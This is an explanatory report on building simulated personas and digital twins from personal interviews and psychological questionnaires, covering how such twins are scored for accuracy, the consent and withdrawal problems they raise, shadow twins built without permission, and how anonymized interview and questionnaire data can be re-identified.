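# Simulated personas built from psychological questionnaires and personal interviews: risks to privacy and fair representation

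## How interviews and questionnaires become simulated personas

A simulated persona is a language model instructed or trained to answer questions as a particular person, a type of person or a character. Researchers and companies build some personas from what real people have disclosed about themselves, usually in a long interview, psychological questionnaires, or both. A digital twin is a persona meant to answer as one specific real person would, and its source person is the person who supplied the material.

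In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and built a simulated persona of each person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the questionnaire answers of 2,058 people in *Database Report* so that others could build personas too. Details of this process, such as what the interviewer asks and the form in which the model receives the answers, affect both a person's privacy and how fairly the persona represents them.

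### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict each next piece of a vast body of writing. That writing contains the speech of many kinds of people, real and invented, and predicting it well requires some grasp of how each of them would go on talking. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the result as a program that has learned to simulate nearly every type of character. Developers then train it further to play one of them, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this account and surveys the evidence for it. If this account is right, it helps explain why a page of instructions can get the same program to answer as somebody else.

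The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including those instructions and any material that accompanies them. A prompt does not change the model itself, so removing the interview transcript removes the persona. However, anyone who still has the transcript can recreate the persona with any capable model.

In fine-tuning, the builder continues training the model on a smaller set of examples, such as survey questions paired with particular people's answers. This changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. The personal material leaves traces in the model that are harder to delete than a document would be.

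### How a psychological scale produces a score

A psychological scale is a fixed set of questions whose answers combine into a score for a trait, an attitude or a symptom. Both projects above used the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* of John and Srivastava (1999), which measures the five personality traits most used in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It has 44 short statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who". The respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

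Soto and John (2017) describe in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* how the statements were developed. Expert judges chose adjectives relevant to one of the five traits from a checklist of 300, and statistical tests on people's descriptions of others narrowed these to about 100. The developers then expanded the adjectives into phrases, because people rate phrases such as "Is outgoing, sociable" more consistently than single adjectives. The inventory takes five to ten minutes to complete.

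Eight of the 44 statements measure extraversion. Five describe an extravert and three describe the opposite, so the scorer reverses those three by subtracting the answer from 6. Here is an invented respondent:

| Statement | Answer | Value in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| Is reserved (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Is full of energy | 3 | 3 |
| Generates a lot of enthusiasm | 4 | 4 |
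| Tends to be quiet (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Has an assertive personality | 3 | 3 |
| Is sometimes shy, inhibited (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 5 | 5 |

The values add up to 29. Divided by eight, that gives an extraversion score of about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The reversed statements guard against yea-saying, the habit some people have of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire says. If a respondent answered 4 to everything, the extraversion score without reversal would be 4, which suggests a fairly outgoing person. With reversal, three of the answers count as 2 each and the score falls to 3.25, close to the midpoint. The protection is weaker for openness, where only two of the ten statements are reversed and the same respondent would score 3.6. Soto and John report that yea-saying and its opposite vary more among adults with little schooling, so an unbalanced scale can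 misdescribe some groups more than others even before a language model is used.

A score also discards information. The invented respondent is both outgoing and somewhat shy, but the score of 3.6 doesn't show this. A persona builder can give the model either the score or the separate answers. With the separate answers to the neuroticism scale, for example, the model receives the person's rating of the statement "Is depressed, blue". The average over the scale's eight statements doesn't show that rating.

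### Building a twin from an interview

Park and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, recruited participants through a survey firm in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant received $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. The semi-structured interview combined set questions with follow-ups that depended on the answers. For the set questions, the team shortened a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological study of life in the United States. They wanted a script by outsiders so that nobody could suspect them of tailoring the interview to the later tests.

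The script has 99 questions, each with a time limit. For the first, participants have a little over ten minutes to tell the story of their life, from childhood onwards. Later questions cover the neighbourhood, work, police, politics, race, health, drinking and drugs, religion, debts and income. Participants get only 25 seconds to state their date of birth and 15 to name their religion.

Software conducted the interviews, and the participants knew this beforehand. A synthetic voice read each scripted question, and speech-recognition software transcribed the reply. The team then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to judge whether the reply answered the question. The software moved on if a participant gave "I am a dentist" as their occupation, but it might generate a follow-up question about particular trails if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire. Because language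 models of that generation handled very long texts poorly, the software relied on running notes about the participant and the latest 5,000 characters of conversation. Interviews averaged 82 follow-up questions and 6,491 words from the participant.

The follow-up questions draw out information that a form would miss. In one exchange, which the team published with identifying details removed, a friendly question about high school led the interviewee to describe an untreated head injury and years of depression. That account can then inform the persona's answer to any survey question.

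To turn the transcript into a twin, the builder puts all of it into a prompt with up to four survey questions and instructs the model to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would". This requires no model training. In 2024 the team used GPT-4o and added notes on each participant that the model had written from the viewpoint of various social sciences. For a revision in November 2026, they reran everything with Claude Opus 5.5 and left out the notes because including them no longer made a difference.

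The revision also compares the interview with other inputs. One is the person's answers to other survey questions, with or without the interview transcript. Another is a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. The least detailed is a demographic prompt, which describes a person only by attributes, in this case ideology, party, race, gender and age, in sentences such as "In terms of age, I am 50 years old". The team also fine-tuned an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and alter) on the participants' own responses.

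Three of the authors have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. Stanford still holds the interviews, and the consent terms restrict their use to academic research.

Other teams have varied the interview. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' procedures for developing scales to design an interview that brings out how people talk about their own personality. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,500 existing interviews with 1,000 public figures from film, sport, science and other fields, averaging 11.5 hours per person. The team has not released the names or the personas, but the approach needs only a public record of a person's speech, so it can be used without that person's cooperation.

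With that much text, researchers must also choose what to give the model. Li and colleagues tried putting a fixed run of up to 1,000 earlier questions and answers in the prompt. They also tried retrieval, in which software finds the exchanges most similar to each new question and supplies only those, so the model receives a different selection of the person's words each time. They experimented with fine-tuning as well.

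### Building a twin from questionnaires

Toubia and colleagues built the Twin-2K-500 data set from four online questionnaires that they ran in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first, 2,058 completed all four. They spent just under two and a half hours in total on the questionnaires and earned $37 each.

The first three waves contained 500 questions. Fourteen were demographic, and 279 came from 19 personality tests. These tests included the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory, scales for empathy, thrift, the need to feel unique and the wish to look good to others, and established clinical scales for anxiety (21 questions) and depression (22 questions). The participants also solved 85 reasoning and knowledge problems and answered 34 questions about economic preferences, such as how they would split money with a stranger. Together, these 412 questions form the persona. The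 remaining 88 are for testing it, and consist of classic experiments on errors of judgement and a series of decisions on whether to buy a product at a given price.

Software writes out every question a participant saw, with the answer options and the one chosen, and this text goes into the prompt. The model therefore receives each separate answer to the depression scale, so the prompt doesn't need to include the total score.

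Questionnaire answers are easier to count and compare than interviews because everyone answers the same questions, including some on matters a participant might never have raised. But a questionnaire captures little that its designers did not anticipate. Toubia and colleagues put their data online for anyone to use because they saw the lack of public data as the main obstacle to checking whether digital twins work, while the Stanford team has not made its transcripts public.

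### Interviews for market research

Firms have a commercial reason to collect the same kind of material. Surveys show what customers choose but often not why, and professional interviewers are expensive. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, measured the effect of using an AI moderator. They recruited homeowners to talk about windows and doors for about half an hour, for a North American manufacturer. An AI moderator interviewed 139 of them and adapted its follow-up questions to their replies. Another 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions without follow-ups, and professional moderators interviewed 24.

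The groups differ in size because the team budgeted about $5,000 for each. That pays for 150 AI interviews at roughly $33 each, or about 30 interviews with a human moderator at $150 each plus the participant's fee. Missed appointments reduced the human group to 24.

The AI moderator drew longer and more detailed answers than the fixed questions did. It reached similar depth to the professionals, covered more themes and, for the same money, uncovered more customer needs. However, people sounded more positive and animated when they spoke to a human. The AI moderator worked only from the transcribed words and had no access to tone of voice or facial expression. The comparison with professionals is suggestive at best because it included only 24 human interviews on a single product category, but a fivefold difference in cost per interview probably matters more to firms than a small difference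 in quality.

Deng and colleagues also used the interviews to build a twin of each participant in the AI and fixed-question groups, then had the twins react to the manufacturer's mailers, commercials and advertising claims. Outset and Listen Labs already sell twins based on interviews, and Simile, Aaru and Expected Parrot sell simulated responses to products, prices and messages.

### Twins, group personas and fictional characters

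A digital twin stands for one person, and that person's own answers show whether it is right.

A persona can also represent a group, such as rural conservative women in their sixties or first-time home buyers. Its builder may use only a demographic prompt or may condense interviews with many people into one description. Because there is no individual to check the persona against, it should be compared with the range of answers that members of the group give. A single persona that always gives the most common answer would misrepresent that range, even if the answer is correct. Researchers therefore often poll many personas as they would poll people, a practice known as silicon sampling.

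Fictional characters can be built from real people's traits. A game studio might combine one interviewee's speech habits with another's temper, and a training company might base a difficult patient on a real set of questionnaire answers. Because such a character does not represent a real person, its answers cannot be wrong about anyone. However, the people whose traits or answers were used, or their families, may recognise what was borrowed.

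These categories overlap. Each of the 1,052 Stanford twins represents one person, but together they form a sample of US adults, which is how most social scientists would want to use them. A character built from someone's entire transcript is in practice a twin, even under a new name. The label a builder chooses is therefore a poor guide to who could be harmed.

### Uses, and the people they touch

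Social scientists mainly want personas so that they can test a survey question, a public health message or an experiment on simulated respondents before they pay for real ones. Marketing departments do the same with advertisements and prices, and designers can test early versions of products on simulated users. Toubia and colleagues also mention professional training, negotiation practice, and mental health and counselling as possibilities for future research. In a training role-play, a trainee might talk with a persona for an hour, which exposes much more of the material the persona was built from than a multiple-choice answer does.

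The person interviewed has the most obvious stake, but the interview also describes other people. The Stanford interviewer asked about partners and children, everyone in the household, arrests and illness among relatives, the parents' schooling and jobs, and relations with the boss. Full answers leave a partial record of several people who never spoke to the interviewer.

The builder decides what goes into the prompt and who may use the persona. The user asks it questions and acts on the answers, often without seeing the transcript. With a public data set, the builder and user may not know each other or the team that collected the data. When a persona stands for a group, its answers may influence a product or policy for members of that group who took no part in any study. These people's interests can conflict. For example, a source person may prefer that the builder omit a diagnosis, while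 others with the same diagnosis may want it included in any persona meant to represent them.

### Why people's own consistency is the benchmark

Researchers test a twin by asking it questions that its source person has also answered and counting the matches. The twin's prompt must not contain those answers, so Park and colleagues withheld the survey answers they were predicting. When predicting a Big Five trait, they withheld every statement used to measure it. They also dropped 27 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, because the interview had already covered the same information. One of these questions asked for the participant's astrological sign, which can be worked out from the date of birth.

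A raw count of matches is hard to interpret, because people do not fully agree with themselves. They misread a question, or have no firm view, or are in a different mood. So both teams asked their participants to answer again about two weeks later. The share of answers that stay the same is the test-retest agreement, and the twin's share of matches can be divided by it:

relative accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves

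In an invented example, a person repeats 80 of 100 answers when asked again, and a twin matches 64 of the 100. The twin's relative accuracy is 0.8. If the person had repeated only 64, the same twin would score 1.0. The formula is meant not to penalize a twin for failing to predict answers that the person would not reproduce either.

The two-week interval is a compromise, because people would remember their answers after a few hours and many would have changed their minds after a few years. Park and colleagues compared their two-week figures with published reliability estimates from panels that the General Social Survey re-interviewed every two years. They found higher consistency in their own data for 108 of the 131 shared questions, as one would expect if few opinions really change within two weeks.

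Test-retest agreement is a benchmark that a twin can exceed. If a person answers "yes" to a question four times out of five, at random, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always answers "yes" will match the person 80% of the time, giving it a relative accuracy of about 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68), although it misses their hesitation. A twin can therefore score near 1 while being more predictable than the person, so researchers who want to know whether it also reproduces the person's doubts have to look beyond the average.

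## Consent to answering questions and consent to being simulated

Most of the twins described so far are based on people who agreed to answer questions for money. Their agreement is informed consent if they give it freely and understand what will happen to their answers. A signature is evidence of that understanding, not proof of it. Consent is also separate from anonymity, since someone may be happy to be named in a study and still object to an anonymous twin that answers in their place.

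### Five permissions behind one signature

A person who signs a consent form for a persona study usually agrees to several things at once. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, want institutions to ask for them separately. Their layered consent has one permission each for collecting data, modelling the person's mind, running simulations, intervening in the person's life, letting the model act in the person's name, passing it to third parties, and any later use. For personas that only answer questions, five permissions matter most:

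| Permission | What the person allows | An objection that concerns this permission alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Recording and analysing the answers | "That question is too private." |
| Modelling | Building a persona from the answers | "Nobody should imitate me, even accurately." |
| Questioning | Putting new questions to the persona | "I never talked about that subject." |
| Sharing | Giving the persona, or its material, to others | "I trusted the university, not its partners." |
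| Acting | Making decisions based on the persona's answers | "You should have asked me." |

Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate the gaps with an invented patient, Diego. His clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, questionnaires and sleep data, then uses it to test whether involving his family would help his treatment. Diego may have agreed to the clinical use of his records without realising that the clinic would simulate his reactions. He might also accept the simulations but refuse to let an insurer use the model to predict whether he will take his medication. The layers of consent are meant to prevent what the paper calls "consent laundering", where permission for one purpose is treated as permission for another.

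Anyone who holds an interview transcript can build a simulated persona of the participant from it within minutes. Since no technical barrier separates collecting data from modelling the person, the terms of the participant's consent have to bind whoever has the file.

### Can one agreement cover questions nobody has thought of?

The argument against relying on a single signature runs as follows:

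1. Consent covers only uses that the person could understand when giving it.
2. Users can ask a persona anything, at any later time and for any purpose.
3. So nobody can understand all of a persona's uses in advance, and consent given once does not cover them.

The argument depends heavily on what "understand" means in the first premise. It is more reasonable to require that people understand the kinds of use and the risks than that they foresee every individual use. Almost no research would meet the stricter requirement, because survey respondents rarely know what analyses someone will run on their answers ten years later. But the weaker requirement supports the argument only if "questions put to my twin" is a single kind of use, and it probably isn't. A woman who wouldn't mind a manufacturer asking her twin about window frames might mind very much if it asked whether she regrets her marriage,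 or if a campaign asked which message would frighten her into voting.

The second premise describes what the technology allows. A builder can promise to allow less, but some companies sell the ability to ask unlimited questions. Customers of Simile, which three of the Stanford authors founded, can "ask infinite questions of their AI people", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Gizmodo quotes.

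Defenders of a single agreement can point to biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for research. Donors usually give broad consent, meaning that they agree to a wide range of future health studies without knowing what these will be, and committees decide which researchers get access. Stored blood samples resemble personas in that both become more revealing as technology improves. A laboratory can now learn far more from an old sample than it could when the donor gave it. If broad consent is acceptable for biobanks, it is hard to see why unforeseen questions alone should invalidate consent to a persona.

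However, biobank studies mostly produce findings about groups, whereas a twin produces statements on behalf of one person. Those statements can misrepresent the person's opinions, a risk that doesn't arise with a blood sample. Biobank oversight is also hard to apply to twins. A committee can review a proposed study of heart disease, but someone with access to a twin can ask it hundreds of questions in an afternoon. The committee could instead approve the purpose and range of topics in advance and check a record of the questions afterwards.

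The biobank precedent therefore shows that a single agreement can be enough, contrary to the strongest version of the argument. It supports broad consent to a stated range of purposes, provided someone independent enforces those limits. It offers little support to a company that lets paying customers ask the personas whatever they like.

### The Stanford procedure

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the revised and retitled version of the Stanford study, describes an unusually careful attempt at broad consent. Because interviews are difficult to anonymize and can contain sensitive material, the team spent more than six months working out the procedure with Stanford's institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves the university's research on people.

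The team told participants that it would use their data to develop AI models that "aim to simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations". It said that other researchers might gain access to these models and the data, strictly for academic purposes. Software would replace participants' names with pseudonyms, but information about their history or political views might still get out inadvertently as researchers used the collection. The team warned that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging", and that the models might become more powerful and infer more than was feasible at the time.

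Participants could withdraw at any time, even after they had finished. The team promised to honour removal requests for 25 years "to the best of our ability", to tell participants about changes in the models that significantly affected their privacy, and to reassess the risks when necessary.

Participants received $60 for the first phase, $30 for repeating the surveys and experiments two weeks later, and up to $10 more each time depending on their choices in economic games. The two-hour interview and the surveys, which took a median of 55 minutes, add up to about three hours, so the basic rate for the first phase was around $20 an hour. That seems too little to tempt many people into a risk they would otherwise refuse. It is also a fixed payment for their time, although the twin can be used to answer questions for decades.

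Park and colleagues have since rerun the 2024 transcripts on Claude Opus 5.5, a model that no participant could have assessed in advance. They had warned participants that more powerful models were likely and had limited the purpose to academic research, so the rerun seems to fall within what participants agreed to. Selling access to the twins would fall outside that agreement. Park and colleagues state that neither the interviews nor the simulations will ever be used commercially, a commitment that matters more because they have stakes in Simile.

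The procedure has two other weaknesses. Participants consented before the interview, when they couldn't know what follow-up questions they would be asked or what they would say. The team instructed the interviewing software not to press anyone who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons, but this only protects people who notice the risk at the time. Someone who had second thoughts the day after a two-hour interview would have to withdraw, and Park and colleagues mention no step at which participants could first read the transcript and remove passages.

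The other weakness is that the academic restriction limits who may question the twins, but not who may act on the published results. In *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the study's lead author, Joon Sung Park, predicts that such agents will "power a lot of future policymaking and science". A participant's twin could therefore contribute to a policy that the participant opposes. Ordinary surveys carry the same risk, but policymakers who use them are at least relying on what respondents actually said.

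### What withdrawal can undo

Park told Stanford HAI that people who change their minds should be able to remove their agent "from all contexts where it is functioning". His team set up a log of every agent's use so that people could see what their agents were doing. Park compared an agent to a person's genomic data, which he thinks should belong to that person and be under their control. Bonagiri and colleagues reject ownership as a way of thinking about such models and would instead give the person enforceable rights to inspect, correct, restrict and shut down the model, whoever holds it.

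The effect of withdrawing consent depends on where the material has gone. If a twin runs from a prompt, deleting the transcript prevents anyone from using that copy again. The builder must also delete anything derived from the transcript, such as the notes that a model wrote on each participant for the first version of the Stanford study. If other researchers have copies, the builder has to find them and rely on those researchers to delete them. This is possible when access requires an application, but practically impossible with a public data set like the one Toubia and colleagues put online, because anyone may have downloaded it.

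Removing a participant from a fine-tuned model is harder. Park and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of additional weights that attach to an existing model, on the answers of many participants at once, so no part of an adapter corresponds to a single participant. The sure way to remove someone is to discard the adapter and train a new one on everyone else's answers, which costs money every time and becomes less practical as the model grows.

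Builders can avoid this problem if they plan for withdrawal from the start. In the InterviewSim project, Li and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning a small open-weight model on interviews with public figures. They trained a separate adapter for each of 100 people, and a single shared adapter on the interviews of all 1,000. Deleting a person's own adapter removes only that person, which isn't possible with the shared adapter. The separate adapters were also more accurate in this experiment. Their answers matched the person's personality profile 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the shared adapter, and contradicted known facts in 16.6% of cases, compared with 18.2%.

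Deletion can't undo some effects. A published average over a thousand people stays published, though it reveals little about any one of them. The individual answers a twin has already given are more of a concern. Park and colleagues make every simulation's survey answers available to approved researchers, so a full withdrawal would have to include those files as well as the transcript. Deleting a twin also doesn't reverse decisions already based on its answers, such as a firm's decision to drop a product that the twins disliked.

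The Stanford participants' right to have their data removed also expires. The youngest, who were 18, will lose it in their early forties. A twin built from a 2024 interview would still answer as the person would have in 2024, unless somebody updated it. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore propose model retirement, in which the builder decommissions a model that has become outdated or unsafe. This would help people who never think to withdraw, including those who have forgotten that they took part.

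### Old answers and new requests

Many organisations hold detailed answers from people who agreed to a survey before anyone was building digital twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested whether such answers are good enough to build twins from. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that the research institute DIW Berlin has run since 1984. The 2023 wave included interviews with more than 28,000 people. The researchers built twins of 500 of them, using 949 questions and answers per person on subjects including health, income, family and attitudes. Their best twins scored 78.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. They conclude that companies don't need special interviews, because the survey answers and customer records they already hold are enough.

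The researchers worked under a contract with the institute, whose licence ruled out closed models from outside companies. They ran open-weight models on their own hardware, so the answers didn't leave their control. This protects the respondents, but the contract was between the institute and the researchers, and it can't by itself establish what the respondents agreed to. Someone who joined in the 1980s cannot have had language models in mind when they agreed to take part.

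The best defence of reuse is that panel members expect researchers to use their answers for purposes they don't know about. Researchers have long used such panels to predict one answer from others, and a twin that exists only for an accuracy test arguably does little more than that. The defence weakens as the twin becomes a lasting product that strangers can question. The panel includes many refugees, whom Kinzinger and Hartmann kept in the pool to preserve its diversity. That makes the twins more representative, but a refugee who answered a public research institute's questions about migration may have particular reasons to fear a model of them that can answer more questions.

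Consent to being simulated is even harder to infer from customer records. People join a loyalty scheme for the discount. They may expect the shop to predict what they will buy next, but joining is weak evidence that they agreed to let anyone interview a simulation of them.

An organisation that is still in touch with its respondents can ask them whether they consent to being simulated. Gallup, the polling company, has been conducting new in-depth interviews with members of its existing US panel to test AI agents built with Simile's method, and Simile advertises a simulation platform "anchored in" that panel. A new interview is an obvious time to explain the new purpose and let people decline it.

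A smaller project shows how researchers can ask for consent a second time. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults typed answers to an AI interviewer so that the researchers could test whether a model could predict their decisions in moral dilemmas. The 26 people who joined in September 2026 agreed on the questionnaire to the public release of their transcripts, with identifying details removed. The researchers had to ask the other 20, who had taken part a year earlier, separately. They left out the transcripts of anyone who refused but used their answers in the analysis.

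This is layered consent, since participants could refuse to share their data publicly without withdrawing permission to study it. The later request also let people decide about publication knowing what they had said, which the original form could not. Su and colleagues say in one place that all participants consented to public release, but in another they explain what they did with those who didn't. The project had no formal ethics review, which the researchers' institutions did not require for this design.

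Medical researchers use dynamic consent, in which participants adjust their permissions over time, usually online. Bonagiri and colleagues want to adapt it for models of people. This would answer the objection that nobody can foresee every question a model will be asked, since the builder could ask the person for permission again whenever a new kind of use came up.

Many people won't reply when asked to renew their consent. Of the 1,458 people whom the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first phase of the Stanford study, only 72% completed the second, which came just two weeks later and paid $30. After ten years, with no payment, the share would surely be much lower. If the builder treats silence as agreement, most people will in effect have consented only once, but treating it as refusal would shrink the collection to those who are easy to reach and happy to respond, so it would represent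 everyone else less well. A sensible compromise is to let existing uses continue when people don't reply, but require an explicit yes for a new purpose or a new kind of recipient.

### People who never signed

A life-story interview describes relatives and other people who haven't consented to the interview or the simulation. If a participant mentions a brother's arrest, the simulated persona can use that information in later answers. The brother may not know that the interview took place, in which case he can't ask anyone to remove the information.

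Requiring consent from everyone an interviewee mentions would be wrong in many cases. People have a right to talk about their own lives, and they can't do that without mentioning parents or partners. A woman who describes a violent father shouldn't need his permission. Similarly, few people think that everyone who appears in a memoir or oral history should be able to veto it.

A reader of a memoir learns what its writer chose to include, but a user can keep asking a twin about the brother and receive plausible details that the interviewee never gave. Park's comparison with genomic data gives a reason to doubt that one person should have complete control over such data, although he doesn't draw this conclusion, because a person's genome also reveals facts about their relatives.

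A builder can reduce relatives' exposure without giving them a veto by removing their names and any details that serve no purpose, or by instructing the twin not to answer questions about other people. Instructions are weaker than deletion because the material remains in the prompt. But if the brother's arrest shaped the interviewee's opinion of the police, a twin without it may misrepresent her. The best approach is probably to delete what identifies the brother and keep what the event meant to her, which someone has to judge passage by passage.

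The personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal shows how one person's permission can expose others. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran the quiz through a Facebook app. People who took it gave the app access to their Facebook data, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect data about their friends too. These friends far outnumbered the quiz-takers and had answered no questions. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to predict American voters' personalities and target messages accordingly.

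The quiz-takers had agreed to have their data collected, but not to Cambridge Analytica receiving it or using it for political targeting, and their friends had not knowingly agreed to anything. It is doubtful that the targeting changed many votes, but the objection to how the firm obtained the data holds either way. Li and colleagues cite the affair as evidence that misuse of personality simulations is a concrete risk. Cambridge Analytica used predicted traits, which are good for sorting people into groups. A campaign with personas could also test a message on a simulated voter and revise it until it worked.

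### Public interviews and shadow twins

The subjects of InterviewSim did agree to be interviewed, and they knew the public would hear what they said. Li and colleagues had annotators check about 32,000 public records, discarded roughly a quarter, and split the rest into 671,424 questions and answers. Their protocol went through an institutional ethics review.

A persona answers as the person it represents, in text that anyone can copy without the label saying it is simulated. This weakens the argument that simulating public figures requires no further permission because biographers, critics and impressionists also study what they have said without asking. A biographer writes about a person, and audiences know that an impressionist is performing. Gathering decades of interviews in one place also allows uses that no single interview does. Li and colleagues accept that this creates risks "beyond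 ordinary viewing", and that the people represented get no direct benefit and may be harmed if the simulation is inaccurate.

They therefore withheld the names, personas, transcripts, web addresses of the sources and trained models. They published the method and a synthetic sample that contains no real interview data. They acknowledge that this can't stop someone else from collecting the same public interviews.

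Keeping the names secret protects the 1,000 people from strangers who might look for their personas, but it also means they can't find out from the paper that they are in it. Confidentiality is a poor substitute for consent here, because people who don't know about a model can't object to it or correct it.

Withholding interview data gives famous people only limited protection against being simulated. Li and colleagues tested personas of the 100 people with the most extensive material. Given only a name and an instruction to answer as that person, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions based on their interviews. Adding 1,000 earlier questions and answers raised this to 89.3%. The difference was larger for open-ended answers. A Claude model judged that about 20% of the answers based on the name alone contradicted known facts, compared with about 12% of those with the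 interviews. GPT-4.1 had evidently learned a good deal about these people during its original training. Anyone with access to the model can therefore produce a rough persona of them without a transcript, and deleting transcripts would not prevent this.

Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a specific person's mind built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The InterviewSim personas fit this definition unless the researchers told their subjects. The term also covers models of private individuals. An employer could build one from emails and monitoring software, or a platform could use its own logs. A model still counts if the builder fills gaps in the record with data about similar people, as long as the builder presents it as showing how this particular person thinks.

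An ordinary advertising profile might list someone as a likely buyer of running shoes, but the owner of a shadow twin can try out an argument, a price or a threat on it and see how the person would probably react. Bonagiri and colleagues give the examples of an employer that simulates an employee's interest in joining a union, and a platform that looks for the moment when a user is most vulnerable to a message. They point out that a more accurate model is more dangerous when its owner wants to manipulate the person.

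The boundary isn't always clear, as the case of Diego's clinic shows. The model was not a shadow twin when the clinic built it if Diego had agreed to it for his treatment. But if the clinic then lets an insurer question the model without telling him, he is in much the same position as someone who never agreed. It makes sense to apply the test to each new use of a model as well as to its construction.

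Better consent forms can't prevent shadow twins, because the people who build them don't ask for consent. Bonagiri and colleagues propose a right to know when someone is modelling or simulating you, along with rights to contest what the model implies and to restrict where others may use it. The other two rights depend on the right to know, because people can't contest or restrict a model they don't know exists.

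## Whether an interviewee can stay anonymous

Researchers who collect interviews usually promise to keep participants' names out of the data. Many participants probably take this to mean that nobody will find out who they are, which is much harder to guarantee. Re-identification means linking a record stripped of its name to the person it describes. It differs from deducing new facts about somebody the attacker already knows, although an attacker may do both. The material behind a persona is especially vulnerable to re-identification, because the details that help a model answer as a particular person also help a reader work out who that person is.

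### Names, pseudonyms and anonymity

De-identifying a record means deleting details that directly identify a person, such as names and email addresses. Pseudonymizing it means replacing the name with a code or an invented name, which keeps everything from one participant together. Whoever holds the list of codes can reverse this. A record is anonymous in the strict sense only if nobody can work out whose it is by any means they might reasonably use, including comparison with other data. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) point out in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* that European data protection law also treats data without obvious identifiers as pseudonymous, not anonymous, if someone might still link it to a person.

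By this standard the Stanford interviews are pseudonymous. Park and colleagues replaced participants' names, but they also promised to honour removal requests for 25 years, so they need some way to tell which transcript belongs to whom. A project could instead give each participant the only copy of the code that links them to their transcript, but anyone who lost it could no longer withdraw, which makes the right to withdraw hard to combine with strict anonymity.

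Anonymity also depends on who is reading. A single paragraph about an untreated head injury in high school and years of depression afterwards may be enough for a sister to recognize the interviewee, though a stranger could not tell who it was about.

### When a unique record points to one person

A quasi-identifier is a detail that names nobody but can single someone out when combined with others. Age, gender and postcode are common examples. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) retells the best-known case. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, obtained Massachusetts medical records without names and compared them with the voter roll, which had names, using the date of birth, sex and zip code listed in both. She found the record of the state's governor, William Weld, and mailed him a copy.

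She could not be certain that she had the right man. Rocher and colleagues estimate a 58% chance that no one else shared Weld's combination of details. They put the chance that her match was correct higher, at 77%, because she would still have had a one-in-two chance of being right if one other man had shared the combination. If the records had also listed his five children, the figure would have risen to 99.8%.

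A record can be unique in a sample, meaning that no other participant has the same combination of quasi-identifiers, even if other people in the population share that combination. *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (Mulder, 2014) examined a Dutch survey panel with 10,997 current and former members. Within this sample, 38.7% had a unique combination of year of birth, gender, occupation, type of profession, field of education and income bracket. If an attacker looks for someone from the Dutch population without knowing whether that person ever joined the panel, and finds a single matching record, Mulder estimates that the match would be right about 0.2% of the time. The rate is this low because the panel covers so little of the population that most people who fit a description are not in it.

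Rocher and colleagues reject the argument, which some companies and statisticians base on such figures, that a match is always deniable because the record could belong to someone else. Their statistical model estimates how likely a match is to be right for a particular person, even when the data set contains only 1% of the population. They calculate that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. This is compatible with Mulder's result, which rests on six fairly coarse details, because each additional or more precise detail reduces the number of people who fit.

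The once-in-500 figure also assumes that the attacker doesn't know who took part. If they do know, being unique in the sample is enough to identify a participant. Participants can reveal that they took part just by telling colleagues that a computer interviewed them for two hours.

### The arithmetic of a questionnaire

Questionnaire answers can act as quasi-identifiers too. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements with five possible answers each, so the number of possible answer patterns is

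5⁴⁴ ≈ 5.7 × 10³⁰

With about eight billion people in the world, that is roughly 7 × 10²⁰ patterns per person. Real answers are less varied, because someone who is talkative is probably also outgoing. Even if the answers varied only as much as 44 independent coin tosses, there would be 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, patterns, which is still more than 2,000 per person. Apart from people who tick the same box for every question, almost everyone's full set of answers is probably unique in the world.

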